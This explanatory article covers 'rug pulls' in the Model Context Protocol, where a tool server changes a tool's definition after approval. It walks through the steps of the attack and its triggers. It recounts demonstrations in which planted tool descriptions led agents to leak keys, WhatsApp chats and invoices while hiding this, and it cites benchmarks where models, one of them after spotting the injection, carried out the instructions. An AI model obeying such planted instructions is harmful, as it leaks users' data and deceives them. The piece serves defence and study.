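# Rug pulls: when an agent's tools change after the user has approved them

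## What does a user approve when connecting a tool server to an agent?

In AI security, a rug pull is a harmful change to an agent's tool after a user or administrator has approved the tool. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to act on other software, for instance by reading files, querying a database or sending a message. Many agents get their tools from programs that someone else wrote and can rewrite at any time, but users and administrators often approve a tool only once.

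Agents usually connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools that separate programs offer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists Claude, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor among the products that have adopted it. The protocol is still changing, and the MCP project describes the revision of 28 July 2026 as the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

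A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents. A client is the software that connects a model to tool servers, passes on the model's calls and asks the user for approval. MCP's documentation calls an application such as Claude Desktop the host and uses "client" only for a component inside it. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, uses "client" in the looser and more common sense, for the whole application.

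### A weather tool, from question to answer

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the example of a tool named `weather_current`, which reports the weather in a given place. Suppose a user has connected the server that offers this tool and asks whether it is cold in San Francisco.

Before the model can use the tool, the client has to find out that the tool exists. It sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool list, with one tool definition per tool. A tool definition is everything the server publishes about a tool. Slightly simplified, the one for the weather tool looks like this:

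```json
{
  "name": "weather_current",
  "title": "Weather",
  "description": "Reports the weather right now in any city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string" },
      "units": { "enum": ["metric", "imperial"] }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The last part is the input schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. This tool requires a location and optionally accepts a choice of units.

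The client combines the tool definitions from all connected servers and passes them to the model along with the conversation. The model picks a tool based only on this text. Shen and colleagues consider the description the most important part of a definition, and it is free text that the protocol does not check. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without the user naming one.

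For the question about San Francisco, the model requests a call to `weather_current` with that city as the location and imperial units. The model cannot reach the server directly, so the client shows the user a prompt if its settings require one, then sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs whatever code it has for that name and returns text, which in the documentation's example reports 68°F and partly cloudy skies. The client adds this text to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

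Nothing in the exchange shows how the server arrived at the temperature. The server may have queried a weather service or made the number up, and it may have stored the user's location before replying. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) point out in *ETDI*, a proposed security extension to MCP, that standard tool definitions also lack anything a client could use to verify who wrote them or whether someone has altered them. A user who approves the weather tool approves a name and some text that the server supplied, and has to infer what the tool does.

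### What the user sees and what the model reads

Users and models do not get the same view of a definition. The table shows the usual division, though clients differ.

| Part of the definition | What it holds | What the user sees | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | The identifier that the client uses to call the tool | Usually all of it | All of it |
| `title` | An optional label for people | The label, if the client displays it | Not needed for a call |
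| `description` | Free text on what the tool does and when to use it | Sometimes, often shortened | All of it |
| `inputSchema` | Arguments, permitted values and a note on each | Seldom shown at approval | All of it |
| `annotations` | Optional hints about behavior, for example that the tool only reads data | Depends on the client | Depends on the client |

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sensible because a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only. Annotations are therefore useful mainly to users who already trust the server for other reasons.

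*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two separate paths through the client: one displays the approval dialog once, and the other puts the tool's definition, unaltered, into the model's context on every turn. The protocol doesn't require the two to match, so a dialog can shorten a description or leave out the schema while the model gets the whole text.

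For *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published by the security company Invariant Labs, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer wrote a tool that added two numbers and took a third, unneeded text argument. The tool's description contained an instruction to the model to read the user's configuration file and private login key and pass both in that argument. When they connected the tool to Cursor, the agent read the files and sent them. Cursor did ask for confirmation before the call, but its dialog showed a short form of the tool's name, and even the expanded view did not display the key being sent. The test covers only Cursor as it was in April 2025, but the same trick could work in any client that shows the user a summary and gives the model the full text.

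### Approving a server, a tool or a call

"Approval" can refer to quite different decisions, and a user may make only some of them.

Approving a server means letting the client connect to it. Users typically approve a local server by adding it to the client's configuration, and a remote one by entering its address and logging in. Rashidi calls this consent "one-shot and coarse" because it covers every tool the server offers.

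Approval also covers more than the right to run the server's tools. Once a server is connected, its tool definitions enter the model's context and can affect the agent even if it never calls those tools. Invariant Labs tested this with a legitimate server that had a tool for sending email and a malicious server that had a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false instruction that the email tool had to send all mail to a certain address for technical reasons. Without ever calling the adding tool, Cursor's agent sent the user's mail to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

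When a user approves a tool, they give the agent permission to call one named tool for the rest of the session or indefinitely. A user who trusts `weather_current`, for example, can choose not to be asked about it again. According to Bhatt and colleagues, clients may prompt the user the first time they encounter a tool, and often identify the tool by its name after that. A server can easily keep the name the same while changing everything else in the tool's definition.

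When users approve a single call, they see the particular request before the client sends it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation. It leaves the design of the interface to each client's developers. Willison advises developers to treat all of these recommendations as requirements.

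Per-call approval gives the user the best view of what leaves the machine, provided that the client displays the arguments in full. A private key in the location field of a weather request would be hard to miss. But the prompt cannot show what the server will do with the location it receives. An agent may also make dozens of calls in one task, and a person who has clicked "allow" thirty times is unlikely to read the next request closely. Shen and colleagues list this consent fatigue as a threat. The obvious way to avoid repeated prompts is to grant a standing permission, which a later change to the tool can exploit.

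In companies, an administrator may decide instead of the user. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between agents and tool servers, lets administrators choose which tools need an approver's consent and set how long each grant lasts. An expiry date limits how long an outdated approval can stay in force, but it doesn't protect against a tool that changes before that date.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires that users explicitly consent to every operation and every access to data, and that they understand what they consent to. Clients can obtain consent with a dialog box, but ensuring that users understand is much harder, because the server does not publish the code that determines what a tool does.

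### Local and hosted servers

A tool server is local if it runs on the user's machine, so that the user holds the code, and hosted if someone else runs it and holds the code.

A local weather server is a program that the user installs, often from a public package registry, and the client exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. As of April 2025, MCP servers were usually of this kind, according to Willison. The user or a trusted expert can inspect the installed files, which stay the same until something updates them. But unless the user restricts the program, it has the same access to files and the network as the user.

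The client sends requests to a hosted weather server's web address over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, and sees only the replies. The operator can replace the program between two requests without changing any file on the user's machine. Since the revision of July 2026, a hosted server can also run behind an ordinary load balancer, a device that spreads requests over many machines, so two successive calls to the same address may reach different copies of the program. A hosted server typically serves many clients, so a change to it can reach all of them at once.

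Beurer-Kellner made the same comparison in an online discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an essay by Elena Cross. He wrote that local servers should go through the checks of the package manager that installs them, whereas remote servers are harder to verify. But a local weather server still has to fetch its forecasts from somewhere, and many local servers do little more than relay requests to an online service. Inspecting the installed code of these servers verifies only part of what they do.

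In both cases, the client identifies the server by its location. MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, and Shen and colleagues write that trust rests on a web address or a local file path. The address or path stays the same when the program behind it changes.

### What can change afterwards, and who can change it

The definition can change. When the client next requests the tool list, the description of `weather_current` may include a new sentence, or the input schema may include a new argument. This is the most visible kind of change because the client receives the new text and could compare it with the old.

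A tool's behavior can change while its definition stays exactly the same. The weather server might start to record every location it receives, or to insert instructions for the model into its weather reports. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool, which a user approves for fetching pictures and setting them as the desktop background. Weeks later, someone alters the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The tool keeps its name and its version label of 1.0, so the client does not ask for approval again. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), who study changes to input schemas in *SchemaCaps*, state that a rule for comparing schemas cannot catch this kind of change.

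The code or its dependencies can change. Most programs rely on libraries that other people maintain, and a fresh installation of the weather server may bring in newer versions of them even if the server's author has changed nothing. New code may change a tool's definition, its behavior, or nothing that anyone would notice. It can also do harm before the agent calls any tool, because a local server's code runs as soon as the client starts it. Invariant Labs compared the problem to a known one in the Python Package Index, a public collection of Python software, where attackers have put harmful code into later versions of packages.

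A server's author can make all of these changes, and usually does so for ordinary reasons such as adding a feature or fixing a bug. Someone who buys the project, takes over its maintenance or acquires its web address can make them too. So can an intruder who gets into the hosted machine or steals the password to the account that publishes the package. A library's author, new owners and intruders can change the library in the same way, and the user of the weather tool has probably never heard of any of them. The client cannot tell who made a change, because the changed tool arrives from the same place and under the same name.

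Harm can occur even when the server isn't malicious. Ameur and colleagues include in their threat model an honest but careless developer who lets a tool accept a wider range of inputs to support a feature. An attacker with no access to the server can then plant an instruction in a web page or message that the agent reads, and get the agent to call the tool with inputs it used to reject.

### Half of trust on first use

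Security engineers use the term "trust on first use" for accepting something at first contact and relying on that acceptance afterwards. The best-known example is SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers.

Each SSH server has a host key, a cryptographic key that identifies the machine. When a user connects for the first time, the SSH client displays a short fingerprint of this key and asks whether to continue. If the user agrees, the client saves the key in a local file and checks the server's key against it at every later connection. As Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* explains, if the keys don't match under strict checking, the client refuses to connect and displays a warning in capital letters that someone may be "doing something nasty". The user has to find out what happened and remove the old record before logging in. The cause may be innocent, such as an administrator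 reinstalling the machine or assigning its address to another one.

The first connection is the weak point, because an attacker who intercepts it can present a false key, which the client will save as genuine. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) acknowledges this. The alternative was to have a central authority certify every host key, but no such system was in wide use on the internet at the time. Ylonen and Lonvick argued that people do not adopt security tools that are hard to use. Allowing unchecked first connections would weaken the protocol, but the internet would still be safer overall than it was with the unprotected programs SSH was replacing. Even so, they advised against allowing such connections by default.

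The design accepts what it sees at first contact and compares every later contact against it. The comparison justifies the risk of accepting, because it limits the attacker's opportunity to the first contact. Tool approval keeps the acceptance but largely lacks the comparison. Rashidi notes that MCP has no mechanism to force re-approval, which would require asking the user or administrator again before the client may use a changed tool. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners and found a check for changes in only one, where it was optional. Without the comparison, an attacker has an opportunity for as long as the tool stays connected.

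Restoring the other half would be harder for tools than it was for SSH. A client could easily store a digest of each definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and check it every time. But a host key should hardly ever change, so a warning about one deserves attention. Ameur and colleagues report that tool servers put out new releases every few days, and users would soon ignore a warning that appeared with each one. A host key also proves only which machine is answering. If the machine's legitimate administrator starts to read users' files, the key still matches and SSH gives no warning. Similarly, a fingerprint of a tool definition covers only the text the server publishes, so it can't reveal a change in what the server does.

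Browser extensions provide a different precedent, meant to avoid the flood of warnings. Each extension declares the permissions it needs, such as access to the pages of a certain site. Updates that require no additional permissions install silently. If an update requires additional permissions that trigger a new warning, Google Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them.

This rule works because the browser enforces the permissions. An extension without access to a site cannot read that site's pages, even if its code tries to. An MCP tool definition has no equivalent enforced permissions. The input schema limits what the agent can send to the weather tool, but not what the server does next, and a local server may have access to all the user's files without having declared it. The browser's protection also has a gap, because an extension that already has permission to read every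 page can begin to misuse it in an update that requests no new permissions, and the browser will install that update without notifying the user.

### The origin of the term

The term "rug pull" comes from the idiom of pulling the rug out from under someone, and became a common name for a type of cryptocurrency fraud. Typically, promoters launch a token, attract buyers, then sell their own holdings or withdraw the pooled money that people trade the token against, leaving the buyers with tokens they can no longer sell.

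Invariant Labs applied the term "rug pull" to MCP tools in its notice of 1 April 2025, to describe a malicious server changing a tool's description after the client has approved it. Cross's essay, which cited the notice, helped to spread the term within days. By 9 April, when Willison quoted Cross's description of the attack, the term meant changing a tool's definition without telling the user. In her description, a user approves a tool that looks safe on the first day, and by the seventh it is sending the user's access keys to an attacker.

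The term "rug pull" soon took on a wider meaning. In June 2025, Bhatt and colleagues applied it to changes in what a tool does, what data it accesses and what permissions it needs, and gave "bait-and-switch" as a synonym. Shen and colleagues list it as "Rug Pull / Dynamic Behavior Change" and group it with identity and supply-chain problems, separately from poisoned descriptions. In the wider sense, the term covers a harmful change to a tool's definition, behavior or code.

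The term "rug pull" comes from cryptocurrency, where the promoter plans the theft before the first sale. Like "bait-and-switch", it fits only those tools that were traps from the start. In Bhatt and colleagues' wallpaper example, either the provider or an intruder could make the malicious change. If it was an intruder, the user was right to trust the author, and checking the author's reputation on the day of approval would have turned up nothing.

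## How does a server swap a tool definition after approval?

A server can swap a tool definition by giving a different answer the next time a client requests its tool list. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, note that MCP has servers send their tool descriptions to the client at installation, but does not forbid them to change the descriptions later. With `weather_current` as the example, an attack goes like this:

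1. The server publishes a harmless definition. According to the description, the tool reports the weather, and it does.
2. The user looks at whatever the client displays, finds nothing wrong and approves the server or the tool. The client files this decision under a name or an address.
3. Some event, the trigger, makes the server switch to another definition.
4. The client requests the tool list again and receives the new definition. The name and title are the same, but the description now ends with an instruction to the model, for example to put the user's latest emails in the location field. The client passes the new text to the model in place of the old.
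5. The user asks about the weather. The model reads the emails with a mail tool that the user approved for other work, and sends them to the weather server as part of the call.

The user could have objected at step 2, but can object at step 4 only if the client compares the two definitions. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that none makes this comparison.

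### Why a change of text is enough

Rewriting a tool description can change what an agent does, because the model reads the description to decide on its next step. Microsoft (2026) compares tool descriptions to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and warns that changing a tool description can redirect an agent as effectively as changing the system prompt. The model receives both in the same context and cannot reliably tell which instructions come from someone entitled to give them. Willison sees this as the central difficulty of prompt injection, the technique of planting instructions in text that a model will read, because models trust any text that is convincing enough.

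The tool's own functions can therefore stay the same. The weather server still fetches real forecasts, while the agent collects the emails using access the user gave it.

The model also can't easily detect the swap, because in a new session it receives only the current definition, with no earlier version to compare it to. It may still refuse an instruction that looks suspicious, but only because of what the current text says.

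### What sets off the change

PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, a reference page from a company that makes a filter for tool calls, lists possible triggers for the swap: a new session, a certain number of calls, a set time, a particular argument value or a remote signal. These triggers differ in who receives the new definition and which tests miss it.

| Trigger | What makes the server switch | Who is exposed | Which tests miss it |
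|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The program has run before | Each user from the second launch on | Tests that start the server once |
| Date | The clock passes a set time | All users at about the same time | All tests before that time |
| Number of calls | A counter reaches a set value | People who use the tool regularly | Tests that make fewer calls |
| Message during a session | The operator signals the server, which notifies the client of a changed list | Whoever is connected, or a group the operator picks | All tests before the signal |

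A trigger changes only what the server will send the next time the client requests the tool list, and the model doesn't get the new text until then. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested request the list at most once per session. In such a client, a tool that turns malicious on its third call keeps its old description until the next session. The server can remove this delay by sending a list-changed notification, if the client responds by requesting the list again. A user who has worked with a harmless tool all morning may then have a different one by the next question.

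A restart is the easiest trigger to build and to catch, since a reviewer only has to start the server twice. A date trigger gives the attacker more control. The server can return the malicious definition for an hour and then restore the harmless one, so anyone who investigates the next day finds nothing wrong. A call counter lets the attacker target people who rely on a tool and avoid those who are only trying it out, including most reviewers.

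A careful reader can also catch a swap on a local server by reading its code. The installed files must contain either the malicious definition or code that fetches it, so the reader can find one or the other before any trigger fires. Users can't read the code on a hosted server, and its operator doesn't need to build in a trigger because they can upload a new definition at any time.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

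The best-known demonstration used a restart. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025), Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected an agent to two servers. One was whatsapp-mcp, a legitimate server that lets an agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other was their own, and its only tool returned a random fact of the day.

At the first launch, the fact tool's description was harmless. From the second launch on, it contained instructions for using the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. The model was to replace the recipient with a certain phone number, supposedly a proxy that would forward the message, and to add the user's recent chats, supposedly as proof of identity. It was also not to mention any of this. Cursor's agent complied and sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number.

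The attack resembles Invariant Labs' earlier one, in which the description of an adding tool diverted the user's email, but here the user had approved a harmless description. The agent never called the fact tool, and it sent the data out through WhatsApp. Invariant Labs therefore considers isolating the malicious server's code useless, since the attack depends only on the model following instructions.

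The swap avoided a new approval of the fact tool, but Cursor still required the user to confirm each call and displayed the message before sending it. The recipient was a bare phone number, which many people would not recognize as wrong. The text appeared to be a short greeting, because a long run of spaces had pushed the stolen chats out of view and Cursor hid the scrollbar. Willison asks developers to stop hiding scrollbars for this reason. He is pessimistic about prompt injection in general, but thinks clients can prevent rug pulls by showing users the original tool descriptions and alerting them to any change.

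Invariant Labs showed that the attack can work, but gave no success rate. For it to work, the user had to connect both servers and restart the malicious one, and the chats had to already be in the model's context when the user sent a message.

In an experiment added two days later, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer used no malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts when it read the message. This took more work because the instructions had to imitate the format of the surrounding data. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, perhaps because of their training or because results are less prominent in the context. If so, an attacker benefits from putting the instructions in a definition. But even a client that caught every swap would not have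 stopped this attack.

### How often the attack succeeds

In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a rug pull as one of 17 attacks on agent products. Their server behaved normally in the first interactions and then switched to stealing data. They made 15 attempts with no defense and 15 with each of two add-on defenses. One defense, MCIP-Guardian, has a second model judge the agent's tool calls. The other, Firewalled-Agentic-Networks, relies mainly on fixed rules.

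| Product and model | Successful attacks, no defense | With MCIP-Guardian | With Firewalled-Agentic-Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Cursor 2.3.29, default settings | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The defenses worked in Claude Desktop but achieved little elsewhere. The zero for Firewalled-Agentic-Networks is less impressive than it looks, because the agent refused in only nine runs and the other six failed for technical reasons. With only 15 attempts per setting, the small increases in the table may be due to chance.

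The rates without a defense are high, but they may not apply to definition swaps. Yang and colleagues describe a server that changes from benign to malicious behavior, but they do not say that the definition's text changed. The requests may also have made the attack easier. In the one exchange they print, the user asks for the weather forecast for README.md, which is a file name. Claude noticed the mismatch and declined. Few people would ask a weather tool for this, and if the other attempts used similar requests, we can infer little from the results about ordinary requests, such as one for the weather in San Francisco.

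The same study also tested a tool whose description was manipulative from the start, written to make the model choose it over a legitimate tool. This worked in all 45 attempts across the three products. An attacker can evidently mislead the model without a swap, so the purpose of the swap is to get past the person who approves the tool.

Song and colleagues are often cited on rug pulls, but they did not test them separately. They made 30 attempts with each of three other attacks on five leading models, and about 66% succeeded on average. Two of the attacks used descriptions that were malicious from the start, and the third led the agent to harmful outside resources. They left out the rug pull because it works like the attacks with malicious descriptions once the user has been deceived. That is a fair argument about how the model reacts to the new text (step 5 above), but it doesn't show whether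 a client would fetch the new definition in the middle of a session or warn the user.

Their other experiments concern the first approval. They submitted a test server, with its harmful functions removed, to three popular catalogs of MCP servers, and all three accepted it. They also showed 20 people a mock catalog of twelve servers, four of them malicious, and the participants had trouble identifying those four. A server built for a rug pull should pass such checks even more easily, because its definition is still harmless.

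In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran a much larger test, also of malicious descriptions in general. They paired 18 models with the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface, and tried 45 attack scenarios on each combination. Their server supplied the malicious text from the start, and each session had only one user request, so the experiment did not reproduce a change after approval.

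The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs. Success usually meant that the agent had issued a call that served the attacker; in 12% of the successful runs, a planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's server. The choice of model mattered far more than the framework. Only 2 of 465 attacks (0.4%) succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 245 of 493 (49.7%) against Amazon Nova Pro. Ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, and in four of them the model identified the text as a prompt injection but then carried out the instruction anyway.

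These results suggest that a swapped description would often fail against the most resistant models. But the scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data, and an attacker can keep rewriting a description until it works.

### Microsoft's invoice scenario

Microsoft published a hypothetical scenario on 30 June 2026 that shows how a swap could happen in a company. A finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can look up approved suppliers, read the team's correspondence with them, and call an outside server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server, but nobody reviews its security.

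Later, a developer at the outside provider publishes an update. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but the description now includes an instruction, disguised as a fraud check, to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each request. If the company's settings do not require re-approval when a description changes, the new text takes effect at once.

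An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, which the analyst has permission to see, and sends the summary to the outside server along with the bank details. The server replies that the details are valid and stores the summary for the attacker. The analyst gets a normal answer, and the default settings may not trigger an alert because the agent has used only approved tools and permissions.

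The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, likewise reported that Microsoft built the example to show the pattern, not to describe a named victim. But Microsoft writes that the techniques behind it were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". It gives no details of any affected organization, so readers cannot tell whether these observations included a definition that changed after approval or only malicious descriptions. Microsoft also sells the security products it recommends for defending against the attack.

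### Definition swaps in real use

As of 19 April 2026, PolicyLayer had found working demonstrations of rug pulls but no confirmed attack with a named victim on a system in real use. Shen and colleagues list the rug pull in their catalog, which includes only threats that someone has successfully carried out, but they accepted laboratory demonstrations as evidence, so the listing doesn't show that a real-world attack has occurred.

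*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a publicly accessible server that swaps its definitions, which the company Pillar Security found in August 2026. The server, named productivity-suite, offers one tool for formatting text and one for summarizing it, and it counts each client's calls. After the third call, its tool list and prompt templates (ready-made prompts that MCP servers can also offer) contain instructions to search for login keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and to hide this from the user. The server also declares support for list-changed notifications, so a compatible client can pick up the new definitions during the session. Pillar Security's researchers sent the running server harmless text, received the malicious instructions after the third call, and matched them to the server's public source code.

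Someone tried to spread this server through GitHub. On 10 August, a single account submitted 23 pull requests, or proposed changes, to other people's AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of them would have added the server to a project's MCP configuration. When Pillar Security checked, the projects had merged none of them, and Fogel reports no victims. The evidence confirms that a live malicious server swapped a definition, but not that it attacked a user who had approved its tools.

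Other malicious MCP servers have done harm without changing a definition. The attacker behind postmark-mcp, a fake email package, added code that secretly copied users' outgoing mail. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (December 2026) reports on servers that pose as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and start malware on Windows computers before the agent has called any tool. Attackers who can persuade someone to run their program have little need to manipulate a model with a tool description. A swap is more useful to the operator of a hosted server, who has no code on the user's machine. This may be one reason confirmed swaps are so rare.

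Another may be that swaps are hard to detect, because a hosted server can return to its old definitions before anyone looks. The agent's log would show approved tools doing their usual kind of work. To prove a swap, an investigator needs a saved copy of the earlier definition or, as with productivity-suite, access to the server's source code.

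## What does the MCP specification require when tools change?

No revision of the MCP specification requires a client to ask the user to approve a tool again after it changes. The rules on changing tools mainly cover how a client finds out that it should fetch a new tool list and how long it can keep using the old one.

The specification marks the strength of each rule with a word in capitals. MUST means an absolute requirement, SHOULD means a recommendation that developers can set aside for a good reason, and MAY means the choice is free. Compliance is voluntary, and the author of a malicious server can ignore the rules for servers. Those rules help compliant programs work together, but protection against a malicious server has to come from rules for clients.

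### From the first specification to July 2026

The first Model Context Protocol specification, dated 5 November 2024, had one rule about tool changes. Servers could declare a capability named `listChanged`, and those that did SHOULD send a list-changed notification whenever their list of available tools changed. Other servers had no duty to report changes. A diagram showed the client requesting the list again after a notification, but the specification did not require this.

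The three 2025 revisions kept this rule and let servers publish more about each tool. The March changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) lists annotations as new. The June revision added structured output, which lets a server publish a second schema for a tool, and the November changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) lists icons as new. A server can change any of these new parts of a tool's definition after approval.

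According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, which had let a server treat a series of requests as one continuous conversation with a client. It also ended tool lists that differ between connections. The table compares the rules on tool changes in the first and current revisions.

| Rule | Applies to | November 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
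| Notify clients when the tool list changes | Servers that declared `listChanged` | SHOULD | SHOULD, for clients that have subscribed |
| Change the list over time | Servers | No rule | MAY |
| Vary the list by the caller's authorization | Servers | No rule | MAY |
| Vary the list by connection, or as a side effect of other requests | Servers | No rule | MUST NOT |
| State how long the list stays fresh | Servers | No rule | MUST |
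| Request the list again when it is stale and needed | Clients | No rule | SHOULD |
| Ask the user to approve a changed tool | Clients | No rule | No rule |

This was still the latest revision in late November 2026. Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), and the newest core change in the project's index of accepted SEPs dates from April. Later entries cover optional extensions and the project's own procedures. Two proposals for giving tools versions, SEP-1575 and SEP-1766, are not in the index. The project publishes a working draft of the next revision.

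### How a client learns of a change

Under the older revisions, a server could send a list-changed notification without a specific request for it. Now the client has to opt in, as Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes. For the weather server, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request and sets `toolsListChanged` to true. This opens a stream, a connection that stays open so that the server can send messages later.
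2. The server acknowledges the request and lists the kinds of notification it agrees to send. If it doesn't support notifications about tools, it leaves them out, and the client SHOULD check for this.
3. The operator changes the description of `weather_current`, and the server SHOULD send a list-changed notification.
4. The client sends a new `tools/list` request and receives the complete current list.

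The server MUST NOT send any notification that the client has not requested. *Notifications*, a Model Context Protocol guide for developers who use its TypeScript code, confirms that under the July revision these messages arrive only on a stream the client has opened. A client that was never programmed to open this stream therefore gets no notifications, even if the server reports every change to clients that request them.

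This is the whole message in step 3:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/tools/list_changed",
  "params": {
    "_meta": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/subscriptionId": 1 }
  }
}
```

The number at the end only identifies the stream. The message doesn't include the name of the changed tool, its old or new text, a version or a reason. A server sends the same message after correcting a spelling mistake as after adding an instruction to collect the user's emails. The list in step 4 doesn't mark the differences either. To find them, the client needs its own copy of the earlier list, which the specification doesn't require it to keep.

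The Model Context Protocol specification is also not quite clear about which changes call for a notification. The rule on its *Tools* page applies when "the list of available tools changes", which a developer could take to mean only that a tool has been added or removed. The *Subscriptions* page has the broader phrase "when tools change", which would include a new description under an old name. An honest developer who read only the *Tools* page might therefore rewrite a tool's description without having the server send a notification. Under either reading, a server doesn't have to report a change in a tool's behavior if the tool's definition stays the same.

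A malicious server can leave `listChanged` undeclared, or declare it and never send a notification. Either way, the client can't tell that the list has changed, and will still receive the new definition the next time it requests the list. An attacker who wants the new text to reach a running session may prefer to send the notification, and the malicious productivity-suite server had declared support for doing so.

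A notification can get lost when the connection breaks, even if the server is honest and the client has subscribed. After a break, a local server has no record of earlier subscriptions, and the client MUST subscribe again. The new subscription covers only later changes, so a careful client would also request the tool list after reconnecting.

### Which lists a server may vary

Under the July revision, a server has to answer a `tools/list` request with the tools the client can currently use. The list may be empty and MAY change over time, but it MUST NOT differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on a connection.

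The second restriction rules out a call counter like the one in productivity-suite, which changes the tool list as a side effect of calling tools. But a server that follows the July revision can still replace a harmless description with a malicious one at midnight for all its users, because the list is allowed to change over time. The rule concerns consistency, and SEP-2567, the Model Context Protocol proposal behind it, gives the safe reuse of stored lists as one reason for it.

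A server MAY also vary the tool list by the authorization sent with a request, usually an access token the client obtained when the user logged in. In the specification's example, the server returns only the tools the caller has permission to use. This is useful in a company where everyone can read invoices but only a few people can pay them. However, the rule doesn't limit servers to leaving tools out, so an operator could target a single account by offering it an extra tool and arguably still comply. A reviewer logged in with another account would never receive that tool.

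An attacker can ignore the restrictions, but they make some attacks easier to notice. If a client sends two `tools/list` requests in quick succession, using the same token on separate connections, a conforming server should return the same tools both times. If the lists differ, either the operator changed the list between requests or the server is breaking the rule, and a few more requests should show which. Before July 2026, a server was allowed to return different lists on different connections, so a mismatch meant very little.

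Servers SHOULD also return unchanged tools in the same order every time. This rule is meant to make lists easier to cache, but a consistent order also prevents false alarms in clients that record one digest for the whole list, because reordering the tools would change the digest.

### A stored list and a change after one minute

Notifications need a stream that stays open, which many clients and servers have trouble supporting. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) therefore proposed a second way to keep lists current, which also spares simple servers, whose tools may never change, from implementing notifications. The proposal became SEP-2549 and is part of the July revision.

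Every complete `tools/list` result MUST now include two fields. The first, `ttlMs`, is the time to live (TTL) in milliseconds, during which the client SHOULD treat the list as fresh. A value of 0 means the list is immediately stale. The second, `cacheScope`, determines who may store the list. If it is `public`, any client or shared gateway MAY store the list and pass it on to any user. If it is `private`, a stored copy MUST NOT be shared between callers with different authorization.

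A list is fresh as long as

now < time of receipt + `ttlMs`.

The example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) uses a `ttlMs` of 300,000, or five minutes. A client that needs the list after two minutes uses its stored copy. After five minutes, the client requests the list again the next time it needs it. If a notification arrives earlier, the stored copy becomes stale immediately.

Suppose a client receives the weather server's list with this value at 10:00, and the operator adds an instruction to the description of `weather_current` at 10:01. The user asks about the weather at 10:02 and again at 10:20.

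| Time | Client that receives a notification | Client that receives none |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Stores the list | Stores the list |
| 10:01 | Knows that something has changed, but not what | Knows nothing of the change |
| 10:02 | Fetches the new list and gives the model the new description | Gives the model the old description |
| 10:05 | Has already replaced the old list | Holds a stale list, but doesn't need one yet |
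| 10:20 | Fetches the list again | Fetches the new list for the first time |

The client in the right-hand column treats its copy as fresh until 10:05. It MAY request the list early if a call fails unexpectedly, for instance because the server no longer recognizes the tool's name or arguments, but a new description causes no such error. The delay can also exceed five minutes, because clients SHOULD NOT use the TTL as a schedule for fetching lists in the background. This client waits until 10:20, when the user needs the tool again. If the server is unreachable then, the client MAY continue with the stale list.

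The delay has one benefit for the user, since the model keeps reading the approved description. But the stored list preserves only the text, so a call still runs whatever code the server has at that moment, regardless of which description the model has read.

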